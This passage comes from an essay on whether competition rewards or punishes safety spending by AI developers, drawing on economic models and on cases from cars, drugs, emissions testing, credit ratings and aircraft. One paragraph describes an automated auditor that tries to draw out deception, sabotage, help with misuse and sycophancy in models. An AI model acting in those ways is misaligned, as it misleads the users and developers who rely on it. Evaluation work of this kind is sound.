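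Reputation also had little effect, as the theory had predicted. This does not refute Klein and Leffler, because customers in the experiment knew only their own experience with a seller, not that of other customers. But they could at least tell when a treatment had failed, whereas most buyers of AI could not tell if a safeguard against a rare disaster had.

A certificate that a developer ran its tests is like verifiability in the experiment, because the buyer learns that the work was done but not whether the tests were the right ones. The buyer must also trust the auditor, whose own care is hard to check and whom the developer may be paying.

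A certificate sways only buyers who already care about what it certifies. A reliable label lets shoppers who care about dolphins pay for products that protect them. If enough business customers cared about strangers' safety, a label could likewise let them pay for a weapons filter. But a customer who wants only a cheap and accurate invoice processor would buy the uncertified one. A careful developer might also get its rivals to adopt its standards, which would make that customer's indifference matter less.

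### A model of the AI supply chain

Many people use AI through a company that has bought access to someone else's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much profit-seeking companies would invest in safety when one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

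The companies move in this order.

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. The provider and each agency bargain over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take it all.

At each step the companies maximise profit, knowing what has happened and foreseeing what will follow. An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

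*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The number *b* is the accident cost that extra training could remove, and *a* covers everything else. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because general safety data suits an agency's needs less well than the agency's own data. The exponent *β* measures how quickly more data reduces accidents.

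In this model, safety wins customers indirectly, by saving the agency the cost of accidents so that it can profitably sell more. Travellers do not choose an agency because it is safe.

Some of those extra sales come from rival agencies, so they add to one agency's profit but largely cancel out for the agencies as a group. Competing agencies therefore aim for more safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their industry's profit. For example, if five agencies sell fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* is 1, then by Tsoy's formulas they aim for a safety level 53 percent higher than the one that maximises industry profit.

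That benchmark is low, however, because it counts only the industry's profit and leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. With those gains included, the same five agencies fall about 3 percent short of the best level, and it would take at least eight agencies to exceed it. Neither benchmark includes the harm that accidents do to travellers, though Tsoy adds it in an extension.

More competitors also do not always mean more safety. Adding agencies reduces each one's profits and therefore its incentive to invest. In this example, going from two agencies to five lowers the level each one aims for by about 17 percent.

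Safety work often costs least when the provider does it, because it helps every agency at once. But the provider suffers no direct loss from accidents and earns money from safety only through its fees. If bargaining gives it half of each agency's gain from using the model, it pays the full cost of extra safety and collects half the benefit. With a flat fee and *ρ* at 0.5, it invests only a quarter as much as would maximise industry profit, provided the agencies also do some safety training of their own. Together the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety work by the provider, but each bargains with it separately.

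As long as the agencies do some of the training themselves, they make up for the provider's low spending, and the final chatbot is just as safe. The industry pays more for the same result, though, because each agency repeats work that the provider could have done once. The provider's underinvestment makes the final chatbot less safe only when the provider would otherwise have done more training than the agencies wanted to do on their own.

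Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower fees without changing investment, if switching between them is costly. Making the provider liable for accidents may not increase investment either. If a regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider recovers the money through higher fees and everyone invests as before. New liability gives the provider and the agencies more reason to invest, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages investment.

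All of this concerns accidents that harm the agency. A travel agency will pay to stop its chatbot from misleading travellers, but it has no reason to pay to stop a stranger from using the same underlying model to plan an attack. For that danger *b* is zero, and under the formulas no one invests in safety beyond the model's starting level. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The paper also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, so it doesn't account for the weapons filter that blocks legitimate requests.

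### Competition and alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that developers already have this kind of incentive. He says the pressure to release new models has also given them strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

His main example is Petri, an automated auditor developed by Anthropic. It puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, help with misuse and sycophancy, meaning flattery of the user. A second model then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that his team finally had a measure it could improve step by step. Scores for bad behaviour fell sharply at Anthropic over 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.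 Rinehart describes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an exception.

The scores are better evidence that models improved than that competition caused the improvement. xAI was competing for customers too, so competition alone cannot be enough to improve models. Once developers train towards a measure, its scores may also improve faster than the behaviour it is meant to track. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not hold as models become much more capable.

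Customers also have more reason to care about some of the faults on Petri's list than others. A company will complain or leave if its AI agent lies to it or sabotages its work, but it may never find out that the agent would help a criminal elsewhere. Customer pressure could therefore explain a drop in deception without explaining a drop in misuse, and Rinehart cites only the overall trend.

The economist Tyler Cowen had made the underlying point about customers three years earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). Replying to Hendrycks, he argued that, at least early on, people will spread and recommend the AIs that please them. He allowed that some people might choose ruthless AIs, but questioned whether everyone wants ruthless employees and said he does not. He added that people could set terms for AIs much as they do for employees, and stop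 investing in AIs that shirk. He asked Hendrycks for a formal model that included these human choices.

Cowen returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). A customer who chooses OpenAI over its Chinese rival DeepSeek gives OpenAI revenue to make more of what they bought, and may influence other buyers. Cowen expects this pressure to favour both usefulness and sycophancy, but considers it fairly benign overall.

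Sycophancy is a larger exception than Cowen suggests, because a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions can spread by pleasing the people it harms. Cowen begins with a similar case from biology, though he sees nothing comparable in AI. Some women prefer unfaithful men and their sons inherit the habit, so the trait spreads even though it harms the women who choose it.

He worries most about military buyers, who he thinks prize obedience to an extreme degree. In his view, the danger then comes from evil or badly mistaken people giving the orders rather than from the AI. He hopes the consumer market will grow as a counterweight. But the same danger exists among civilians, since a fraudster also wants an obedient model, and good terms between a user and an AI protect only the user. Criminals are probably too small a market to determine what developers build, but ordinary customers, who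 are a large one, have little reason to pay for safeguards against criminals.

### Belief in safety as a commercial advantage

In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026), technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's caution helps it hire. He says its people sincerely believe they take the dangers of AI more seriously than anyone else, and that this belief unites the company. Researchers get to build the most powerful technology they can imagine while seeing themselves as careful enough to handle it. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, fought among themselves after ChatGPT turned the research lab into a consumer business, and many left for Anthropic.

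If Thompson is right, precaution can be profitable even when customers are indifferent to it. Suppose the weapons filter in the earlier example helped the developer recruit engineers worth $5 million a year more to it than those it would otherwise have hired. The filter's private return would rise from a loss of $4.7 million to a gain of $0.3 million. Staff may care about strangers whom customers ignore, and they can see much of the testing that is hidden from customers. His argument is therefore the best answer here to the problem of the obedient model. But he gives no figures on hiring or productivity, and his evidence comes mostly from one company.

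Thompson's examples also show how a sincere belief can lead a company to favour precautions that happen to suit its business. When Anthropic released its Fable model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for business customers on plans where it had promised to keep none. The company said it needed the data to catch attempts to get around its safeguards and would not train models on it. Thompson suspects it will eventually do so, because records of real use are so valuable for improving models.

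Anthropic also planned to make Fable secretly less effective for customers building their own advanced language models. It said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but those developers are also its competitors. The secrecy was controversial, and Anthropic soon began openly sending such requests to an older model instead.

In both cases the company limited what customers could do or keep private, so it was not simply obeying them. But both measures served its commercial interests, which makes them poor evidence that it would protect outsiders at a loss. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is a harder test. The department wanted to use the company's models for any legal purpose, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Out of conviction, the company opposed a powerful customer of the kind that Cowen expects to select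 for obedience.

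## The case that competition leaves owners room to choose

A company can refuse a powerful customer on principle only if it can do without the money. Profit or cash beyond what a firm needs to stay competitive is called slack, and the firm's owners can spend it as they choose. People who think developers have plenty of slack can accept that markets select among firms without having to claim that caution is profitable. They think selection is too slow and imprecise to determine how careful a developer is, which leaves much of that decision to its owners.

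### Winter's objections

The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his Yale dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), using simple models of an industry evolving under competition. Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions he had not mentioned. Hodgson writes in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) that Winter was trying to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour firms that maximise profit. Winter's critique therefore limits Friedman's argument without rejecting it.

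A firm has to beat only the rivals it actually has. Alchian made this point himself when he compared business to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). The economist Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that active competition would eventually leave only firms at or very near the best possible performance. But this can happen only if some firm performs that well. If every frontier developer spends a tenth of its budget on precaution, that spending puts none of them at a disadvantage until a less careful company enters the market.

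Selection also depends on developers keeping their policies stable. Suppose a developer wins its customers while it is careful, then loosens its rules once it is large. It grew under the careful policy, but the looser one now covers a bigger share of the industry. This could easily happen, because developers can rewrite their safety frameworks at any time.

Market conditions may also change before selection eliminates cautious developers. Richard Nelson and Winter warned in 1982 that the most profitable way of running a firm in one market may not be the most profitable in another. Suppose caution makes a developer shrink by a tenth relative to a rival in each of two years. Then an accident elsewhere frightens customers, and caution makes the developer grow by a tenth relative to the rival in each of the next two. After four years, the cautious developer has lost only 2 percent relative to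 its rival.

Nelson and Winter built a model in which firms that maximise profit take over, but prices in the model never change and every firm has the same technology. AI developers set their own prices and keep many of their methods secret.

The most profitable policy may not be the safest for the firm. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which owners who want the highest expected dividends withdraw any cash above a certain level. A run of losses eventually bankrupts their firm, while a firm that keeps more cash is more likely to survive. Keeping cash in reserve is different from taking precautions against harm, but the reserve can also help a developer get through a delayed release.

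### Which traders survive

Economists have studied selection most precisely among traders in financial markets. In an invented example, a group of traders put everything they have into a pool every day, each dividing their money between a bet on rain and a bet on dry weather. They then share the pool in proportion to how much each bet on the correct outcome. The true chance of rain is 60 percent.

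Ann knows this and puts 60 percent of her money on rain. Bob thinks the chance is 50 percent and splits his money equally. A wet day multiplies Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 50/60, and a dry day multiplies it by 50/40. Over ten days with six wet ones, the result is

(50/60)<sup>6</sup> × (50/40)<sup>4</sup> = 0.82

so Bob has lost 18 percent relative to Ann. If they keep playing, his share of their combined wealth will approach zero.

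Blume and Easley proved a general version of this in 1992. Among traders who save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next period eventually own everything. In the pool, this means dividing the money according to the true odds, as Ann does.

But if nobody in the market bets as Ann does, traders who predict badly may outlast traders who predict well. Carl also knows that the chance of rain is 60 percent, but he likes to gamble and puts 90 percent of his money on rain. Over the same ten days, he loses about 95 percent of his wealth relative to Bob, who has the odds wrong.

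Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and assumed that they were all equally patient, meaning that they discount future money at the same rate. With those changes, the traders who predict accurately end up with the wealth and the others disappear from the market.

Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to any economy with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, provided that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. A taste for gambling then no longer affects who survives. Bob thinks a long record with rain on 60 percent of days is practically impossible, so he sells his claim to wealth in that future, which is the one that happens, and buys claims on futures he thinks likelier.

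### From traders to developers

The market may not remove investors who underestimate the dangers of AI, or the reckless developers they fund, because markets for AI risk are far from complete. Nobody can buy a claim that reliably pays out after a catastrophe, and the insurance industry may be unable to cover one. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, the traders with accurate beliefs may be the ones who vanish. Optimists can push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders choose to save less and spend more now, so they own less and less of the market.

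The theorems also describe an eventual outcome, which can take a very long time to arrive. The table applies the pool's arithmetic to three mistaken traders, each betting against someone who knows the true odds.

| True chance of the event | Trader's estimate | Typical number of rounds to lose half of relative wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 34 |
| 60% | 55% | 136 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 3,600 |

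If a round lasts a year, an investor who thinks a rare disaster is half as likely as it really is will take about 3,600 years to lose half his wealth relative to a better-informed investor. Selection among investors therefore does almost nothing to correct mistakes about rare disasters.

The theorems are about traders' beliefs, but a founder may understand the danger perfectly and pay for precautions because she cares about strangers. If those precautions earn the firm nothing, she is like a trader who spends her wealth instead of saving it, and the theorems don't guarantee that she will survive in the market.

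It does give some to a patient owner. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley model firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Let *β* be the value an owner puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, and let *R* be what an extra dollar invested in the firm returns after a year. If

*β* × *R*

is consistently higher for one owner than for another, the second owner's share of the industry's capital shrinks towards zero. Suppose a reckless firm returns 3.0 and a cautious one 2.7. The cautious owner can keep up if her *β* is 0.9 and her rival's is 0.81, because both products are then 2.43. The rival earns more but takes more out of the business. This helps only against owners who do take money out, so it offers little comfort in a race where everybody reinvests everything.

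In this model, when all owners are equally patient, only firms that maximise profit survive, as Friedman expected. But capital can keep moving back and forth among the survivors forever, because prices change as some firms grow, and this changes how the firms rank by profit.

Outside investors further weaken selection among firms, because a firm can last as long as somebody will fund it. Blume and Easley give examples in which investors with mistaken expectations grow richer and keep unprofitable firms going. A backer who values safety for its own sake isn't making a mistake, but she could also keep an unprofitable firm going for as long as her money lasts.

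### Efficient and inefficient firms side by side

Competition does not quickly remove inferior firms. If it did, the survivors in any industry would be about equally efficient, but their productivity varies widely. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), Chad Syverson reports that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th, using the same measured labour, equipment and materials. In China and India the average ratio is more than five to one.

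Better workers explain part of the gap. In *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, Fox and Smeets (2011) found that accounting for differences in workers' pay, schooling and experience reduced the ratio only from 3.27 to 2.68 across eight Danish industries.

The cost of precaution looks small beside gaps of this size. If two equally efficient developers spend 20 percent and 5 percent of their budgets on precaution, they have 80 and 95 cents of every dollar left for everything else, a ratio of about 1.19. The more cautious developer could easily make up that difference with better managers or engineers.

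Other findings in Syverson's survey are less encouraging. More productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. A firm also keeps only about 60 to 80 percent of its productivity advantage from one year to the next, so the advantage halves in roughly one and a half to three years. Errors in the data probably make leads look shorter than they are. Still, the wide productivity gap within an industry lasts partly because different firms are at the top and bottom at different times.

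An inefficient factory can also survive on local orders, while customers almost anywhere can switch to a better AI model. A factory can stay in business while making half as much as the best one, but a developer that far behind would probably no longer be at the frontier. The evidence on factories shows that inefficient firms can survive competition for years, but not that they stay influential.

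The small number of frontier developers also makes selection less precise. Suppose precaution lowers growth by a tenth, while talent and luck raise or lower it by half. With only four firms, the most careful might well grow fastest, whereas among a thousand, differences in talent and luck would average out and the careful firms would clearly lose ground.

### How Darwinian AI development is

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks used. But they regard these as minimum conditions, which a process can meet while being only slightly Darwinian. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that compares processes along several dimensions, such as how closely copies resemble the original and how much success depends on an individual's own qualities.

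AI development differs from typical biological evolution in two main ways. Animals inherit their traits mostly from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can also partly predict what a change will do and can redesign a system from scratch, while evolution mostly proceeds by small, undirected steps.

Boudry and Friederich think dog breeding is a better comparison. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and many breeds are gentle because owners wanted gentle dogs. Breeding also meets all three conditions, but it doesn't produce the selfishness that Hendrycks expects from selection in the wild. People likewise decide which AI systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks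 that AI systems able to copy themselves and compete without human control would be a grave danger.

Boudry and Friederich write about the selection of AI systems, but their argument about copying applies to companies as well. If developers quickly adopt one another's methods, careful and careless firms may not stay different long enough for selection to matter. Copying could spread a cheap new safety test through the industry, but it could also spread the habit of skipping an expensive one. Companies also grow without producing offspring, and Boudry and Friederich class that kind of growth, as in the rise of empires, as a marginal case of natural selection.

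The comparison with dogs is less helpful to a cautious founder, because customers do much of the breeding in a market and may have no interest in safeguards that protect other people. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results no company wanted, and say the outcome depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability. In a later essay, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry concedes that developers in a race may be tempted to compromise safety and release untested products. He and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that competition will breed selfish machines, but a developer can lose business to a less careful rival even if neither builds one.

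### Few developers and scarce computing power

Slack is most likely where newcomers cannot easily enter. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Like Bengio's 2025 report, they pointed to the high cost of training a model and the low cost of running it. Limited data, skilled staff and computing power make it even harder for a new company to catch up. They expected one or a few producers to make the leading models, with much fiercer competition among weaker models.

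They thought such concentration might make developers more careful, since there would be less pressure to race and a dominant developer would suffer more of the consequences of its own mistakes. But they warned of other dangers, including the damage a single flaw could do if much of the economy relied on one model.

But a developer with few competitors can still have little slack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are still competing at the frontier, and even two sellers can cut prices until neither recovers the cost of training. Scarce computing power helps developers only if they already have it. If they have to bid against one another for chips, much of the profit from scarcity may go to the chip makers. A developer short of chips also has to run safety tests on chips it would otherwise use to serve paying customers or build its next model.

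The main reply to the case for slack is that developers will spend it on the race. For a developer,

slack = revenue + outside funding − running costs − cost of keeping up with rivals

and the last item depends on what the rivals spend. Suppose two developers each earn $30 billion a year, pay $12 billion to serve their customers and need $15 billion to train a competitive model. Neither has outside funding, so each has $3 billion of slack. If one of them puts its $3 billion into a better model, the other must do the same to keep up. Both have then used up their slack, and neither is ahead.

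Having few rivals can make this worse. Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may do better by giving up some profit if this hurts its competitors more. A developer might cut its prices, losing $1 billion itself but costing its only rival $2 billion. In an industry with a thousand firms, the same price cut would hardly affect any one of them. Having few rivals can therefore give developers both slack and a reason to use it against each other.

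The reply is strongest when developers are close together and extra spending reliably produces a better model. It is weaker if a chip shortage keeps developers from turning more money into faster progress, or if one developer is too far ahead for its rivals to threaten. It also assumes that every owner with money to spare wants to race. The two owners in the example would keep their slack if both preferred to spend it on something else, but either could end that arrangement by racing.

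### Slack in careless hands

An owner with room to choose may also choose to be reckless. Some precautions pay for themselves, so a developer that neglects them loses customers or pays damages, and those losses would be hard to sustain under strong competition. A founder who thinks the dangers are exaggerated can absorb them if he has enough cash and enough votes to overrule other shareholders. Vipra and Korinek want regulators to set safety and quality standards for the leading models partly because customers have less power over a dominant firm.

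Suppose that five developers who cared only about profit would each spend 5 percent of their budgets on precaution, because spending any less would cost them more than it saved. Slack in competition lets four owners raise this to 10 percent and lets the fifth, who is impatient, cut it to 1 percent. If the five developers are the same size, the industry average rises from 5 to 8.2 percent. That is an improvement if the danger depends on the average, but if a single careless release could cause a catastrophe, the fifth owner's choice may matter more than the choices of the other four.

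## When caution paid in other industries and when it did not

The three positions imply different outcomes for firms outside AI. If competition removes cautious firms, a company that spends more on safety should lose customers to one that spends less. If caution wins customers, the company that spends more should gain them. If owners have room to choose, careful and careless companies should both survive for years. The history of carmakers, a drug company, garages, rating agencies and an aircraft maker gives each position some support. The outcome depended largely on whom a precaution protected and whether buyers could see it.

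### Cars

In September 1955, Ford began to advertise its 1956 cars on safety, which no carmaker had made a major selling point before. Every car came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, while padding and seat belts cost extra. General Motors' Chevrolet division pulled ahead that winter, and by March Ford was moving back to style and performance. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

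Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, disputed this. Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while General Motors stayed at 50.8 percent. By Ford's count, buyers ordered padding for 45 percent of its 1956 cars and belts for about one in seven, although Ronan also gives a figure of 11 percent for belts. By comparison, only 4 percent of Ford's buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. Demand for belts may have exceeded orders, because Ford could not keep its dealers stocked. It wanted 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month.

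These orders are better evidence than the market share. The campaign lasted only about half the model year, and Chevrolet had restyled its cars more than Ford had. Ford's share also rose again in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after the company returned to its old advertising. Ronan repeats a claim by Ford officials that the campaign sold 200,000 more cars than expected, about an eighth of the year's sales, but that figure depends on how low their expectations were. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an article on the enthusiasts' site Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence that Ford lost sales to Chevrolet. The campaign probably had little effect on sales either way. In a questionnaire that Ford released, 14 percent of people who bought its 1956 cars gave safety as their most important reason.

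The campaign may have ended because of pressure from General Motors rather than customers. Ronan cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who wrote that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. Yet for a few months, competition made General Motors, Ford's largest rival, slightly more careful. By late 1955 it had started to offer belts, after first saying that it would not.

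The conditions favoured Ford because its precautions protected the people who paid for them, and buyers could see a padded dashboard in the showroom. The strength of a belt was harder to judge. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, tried 39 brands in 1956 and found 26 unacceptable, including belts that Chevrolet offered as an option. Some drivers did not want belts. Nash Motors had put them in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000. Ford was unsure whether its customers wanted belts, so it left them optional. Putting five belts in every car would have cost Ford $25 a car, or $37.5 million for the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell.

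Volvo had more lasting success. In 1959 it introduced the three-point belt, which crosses the chest as well as the lap, and let other carmakers copy the design. It gave up any lead the belt might have brought, but went on to build its brand around safety. It is hard to say how many people buy a Volvo for that reason, and the company has stayed small, selling roughly one in every hundred new cars worldwide. A carmaker can survive on a minority of customers who care more about safety than most, but a frontier AI developer might not be able to if the cost of a leading model keeps rising faster than its revenue.

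### The Tylenol recall

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson. The company recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost it roughly $100 million, and brought the product back in sealed packages. By the estimates usually quoted, Tylenol's share of the American market for non-prescription painkillers fell from about 35 percent to less than 10, but recovered to around 30 percent a year later.

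Conditions were close to ideal for caution to win customers. The customers themselves were in danger, the whole country had heard about the deaths, and a shopper could check the seal on a bottle before buying it. Johnson & Johnson also had a valuable brand to protect, which gave it the motive that Klein and Leffler describe.

The recovery is weaker evidence about precaution before an accident. Johnson & Johnson had not poisoned the capsules, so customers had less reason to distrust it than if the fault had been in its own factory. Coupons and advertising also helped bring them back. Nobody can observe how Tylenol would have sold without the recall, although it is hard to believe it would have sold better.

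The seals put Johnson & Johnson at a disadvantage only briefly, because within weeks the Food and Drug Administration required tamper-resistant packaging for most non-prescription medicines, and rivals had to pay for seals too. Askell and colleagues give a similar explanation of why drug makers do not race to the bottom.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages. The state sets the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. A strict test protects the public from air pollution, but the driver who pays for it just wants to pass.

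Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same area. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only about 7 percent of cars fail, so each rival turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first rival's effect was probably about three times as large.

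Honest differences between garages do not easily explain the rest of the pattern. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when more garages were nearby. Rivals also had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Each rival affected garages in their first year of testing, which most needed customers, about four times as strongly as established ones.

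The most revealing result was that extra rivals clearly raised the pass rate for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had practically no effect on newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer shortly before the test, but this resets several indicators, which stay unset until somebody has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on the older cars but only one on the newer cars, which made the trick harder on the newer ones.

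Garages have a strong reason to please their customers. Bennett and colleagues found that drivers whose cars failed the test were 11 percent less likely to come back the following year. A car such as a Jeep Grand Cherokee may need more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and about half of that is gross profit, so losing a regular customer costs a garage far more than the test brings in.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain competition caused the leniency, since garages choose where to open. The effect they estimate is also modest. Nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, about 2 percent of the number of failures. Earlier research they cite, from New York and elsewhere, suggested that inspectors fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail. If the rate at these garages was similar, most of the cheating would have happened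 without nearby rivals, although more distant ones may have contributed.

The study is stronger evidence that competition gives garages an incentive to be lenient than that it drives strict garages out of business. It shows that garages became more lenient when they had more rivals. About a fifth of the garages stopped testing during the period, but Bennett and colleagues did not check whether strict ones closed more often.

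The garages still cast serious doubt on the hope that better information will make caution profitable. Customers could easily tell which garages were strict, and some used that knowledge to go elsewhere.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Investors see the rating for free. The company wants a high rating, while investors lose money if the rating is too generous. Even investors do not always want accuracy, because a downgrade lowers the value of bonds they already own. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends".

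Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the bond rating business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. In real estate its average share rose from 17 percent in the late 1990s to 42 percent in the early 2000s, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

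Becker and Milbourn used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share grew by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings rose by about a fifth of a step on average, as if one company in five had moved up from A-minus to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine.

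The higher ratings seemed to separate safe companies from risky ones less well. If they had still done this as well as before, the increase would have done little harm. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's market share was small, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe enough for cautious investors. When Fitch's share was large, they were 2.2 times as likely.

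Becker and Milbourn favor an explanation that follows Klein and Leffler, in which a new rival reduces the future profits that give an agency a reason to rate honestly. Agencies also rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final repayment, so a generous rating may go unnoticed for a long time. Companies could not have shopped for the most generous of the three agencies, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays.

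The business grew despite weaker ratings. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007. Much of the industry's extra profit probably came from complex products, such as bundles of mortgages, which the study did not cover.

This finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved features of each industry that might affect both. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this kind of objection and repeated their analysis using the share Fitch could have been expected to reach given its position in 1995, so that later events in an industry could not distort the result. The rise in ratings seems possible but unproven. Even if competition did not inflate ratings, that alone would not explain why they became worse at predicting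 defaults.

Research on the credit ratings of governments is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

In other markets, competition has improved accuracy. Becker and Milbourn mention research finding that it had good effects among share analysts and that ratings of insurers became more informative after a second agency entered. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' forecasts they use, and they soon learn whether a forecast was right. Bond ratings lack both advantages, as does testing AI models for rare disasters when the developer pays for it.

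### Whether firms that cut corners stay competitive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the hope that reckless developers will be too incompetent to be dangerous. "Corner-cutting is often competitive," they write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book. They point out that Boeing and Volkswagen were giants in competitive industries before their scandals and remain so.

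Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that turned on the pollution controls when it detected an official test. Regulators found that some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, according to AEI, a think tank. The extra pollution harmed the general public, and no buyer could have noticed it. The fraud came to light in September 2015, and in 2016 Volkswagen sold about 10.3 million vehicles, more than any other carmaker.

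Fines, repairs and compensation have cost the company more than €30 billion, or roughly €2,700 for each of about 11 million cars. That is probably more than the fraud saved. But a manager who had put the chance of discovery at one in ten would have expected to pay only €270 a car. Cheating can therefore look profitable beforehand even if it ends in heavy losses for the company.

Boeing fits the claim less well. Two of its 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Yudkowsky and Soares say managers had known about the system's flaws and played them down. Passengers bore the danger and had little idea which planes were safe. The airlines that chose the planes had other concerns, including the cost of training pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the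 airline's pilots needed simulator training.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, in the United States for 20 months. Boeing and Airbus had each delivered about 800 airliners in 2018. In 2019 Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863, so Boeing's share of their combined deliveries fell from about half to 31 percent. Boeing also removed more orders from its books that year than it added. In January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion, and it lost money every year from 2019 to 2024. Its share of deliveries was still 31 percent in 2024, although by then a pandemic, a strike and a panel that blew out of another MAX in flight had added to its troubles.

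Boeing survived partly because airlines had no ready alternative. It and Airbus build nearly all large airliners, and Airbus already had years of orders waiting, so an airline that cancelled its Boeing planes would have waited years for replacements. Boeing's survival is therefore better evidence that weak competition gives firms slack than that cutting corners makes them competitive.

The examples also favour the claim because both companies were large enough to absorb enormous losses. Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, could not absorb its losses and went bankrupt in 2017, after its faulty inflators killed drivers and led to the largest recall in car industry history. A company's continued size also does not show that it gained from recklessness. Volkswagen might have sold as many cars, and kept the €30 billion, if it had been honest.

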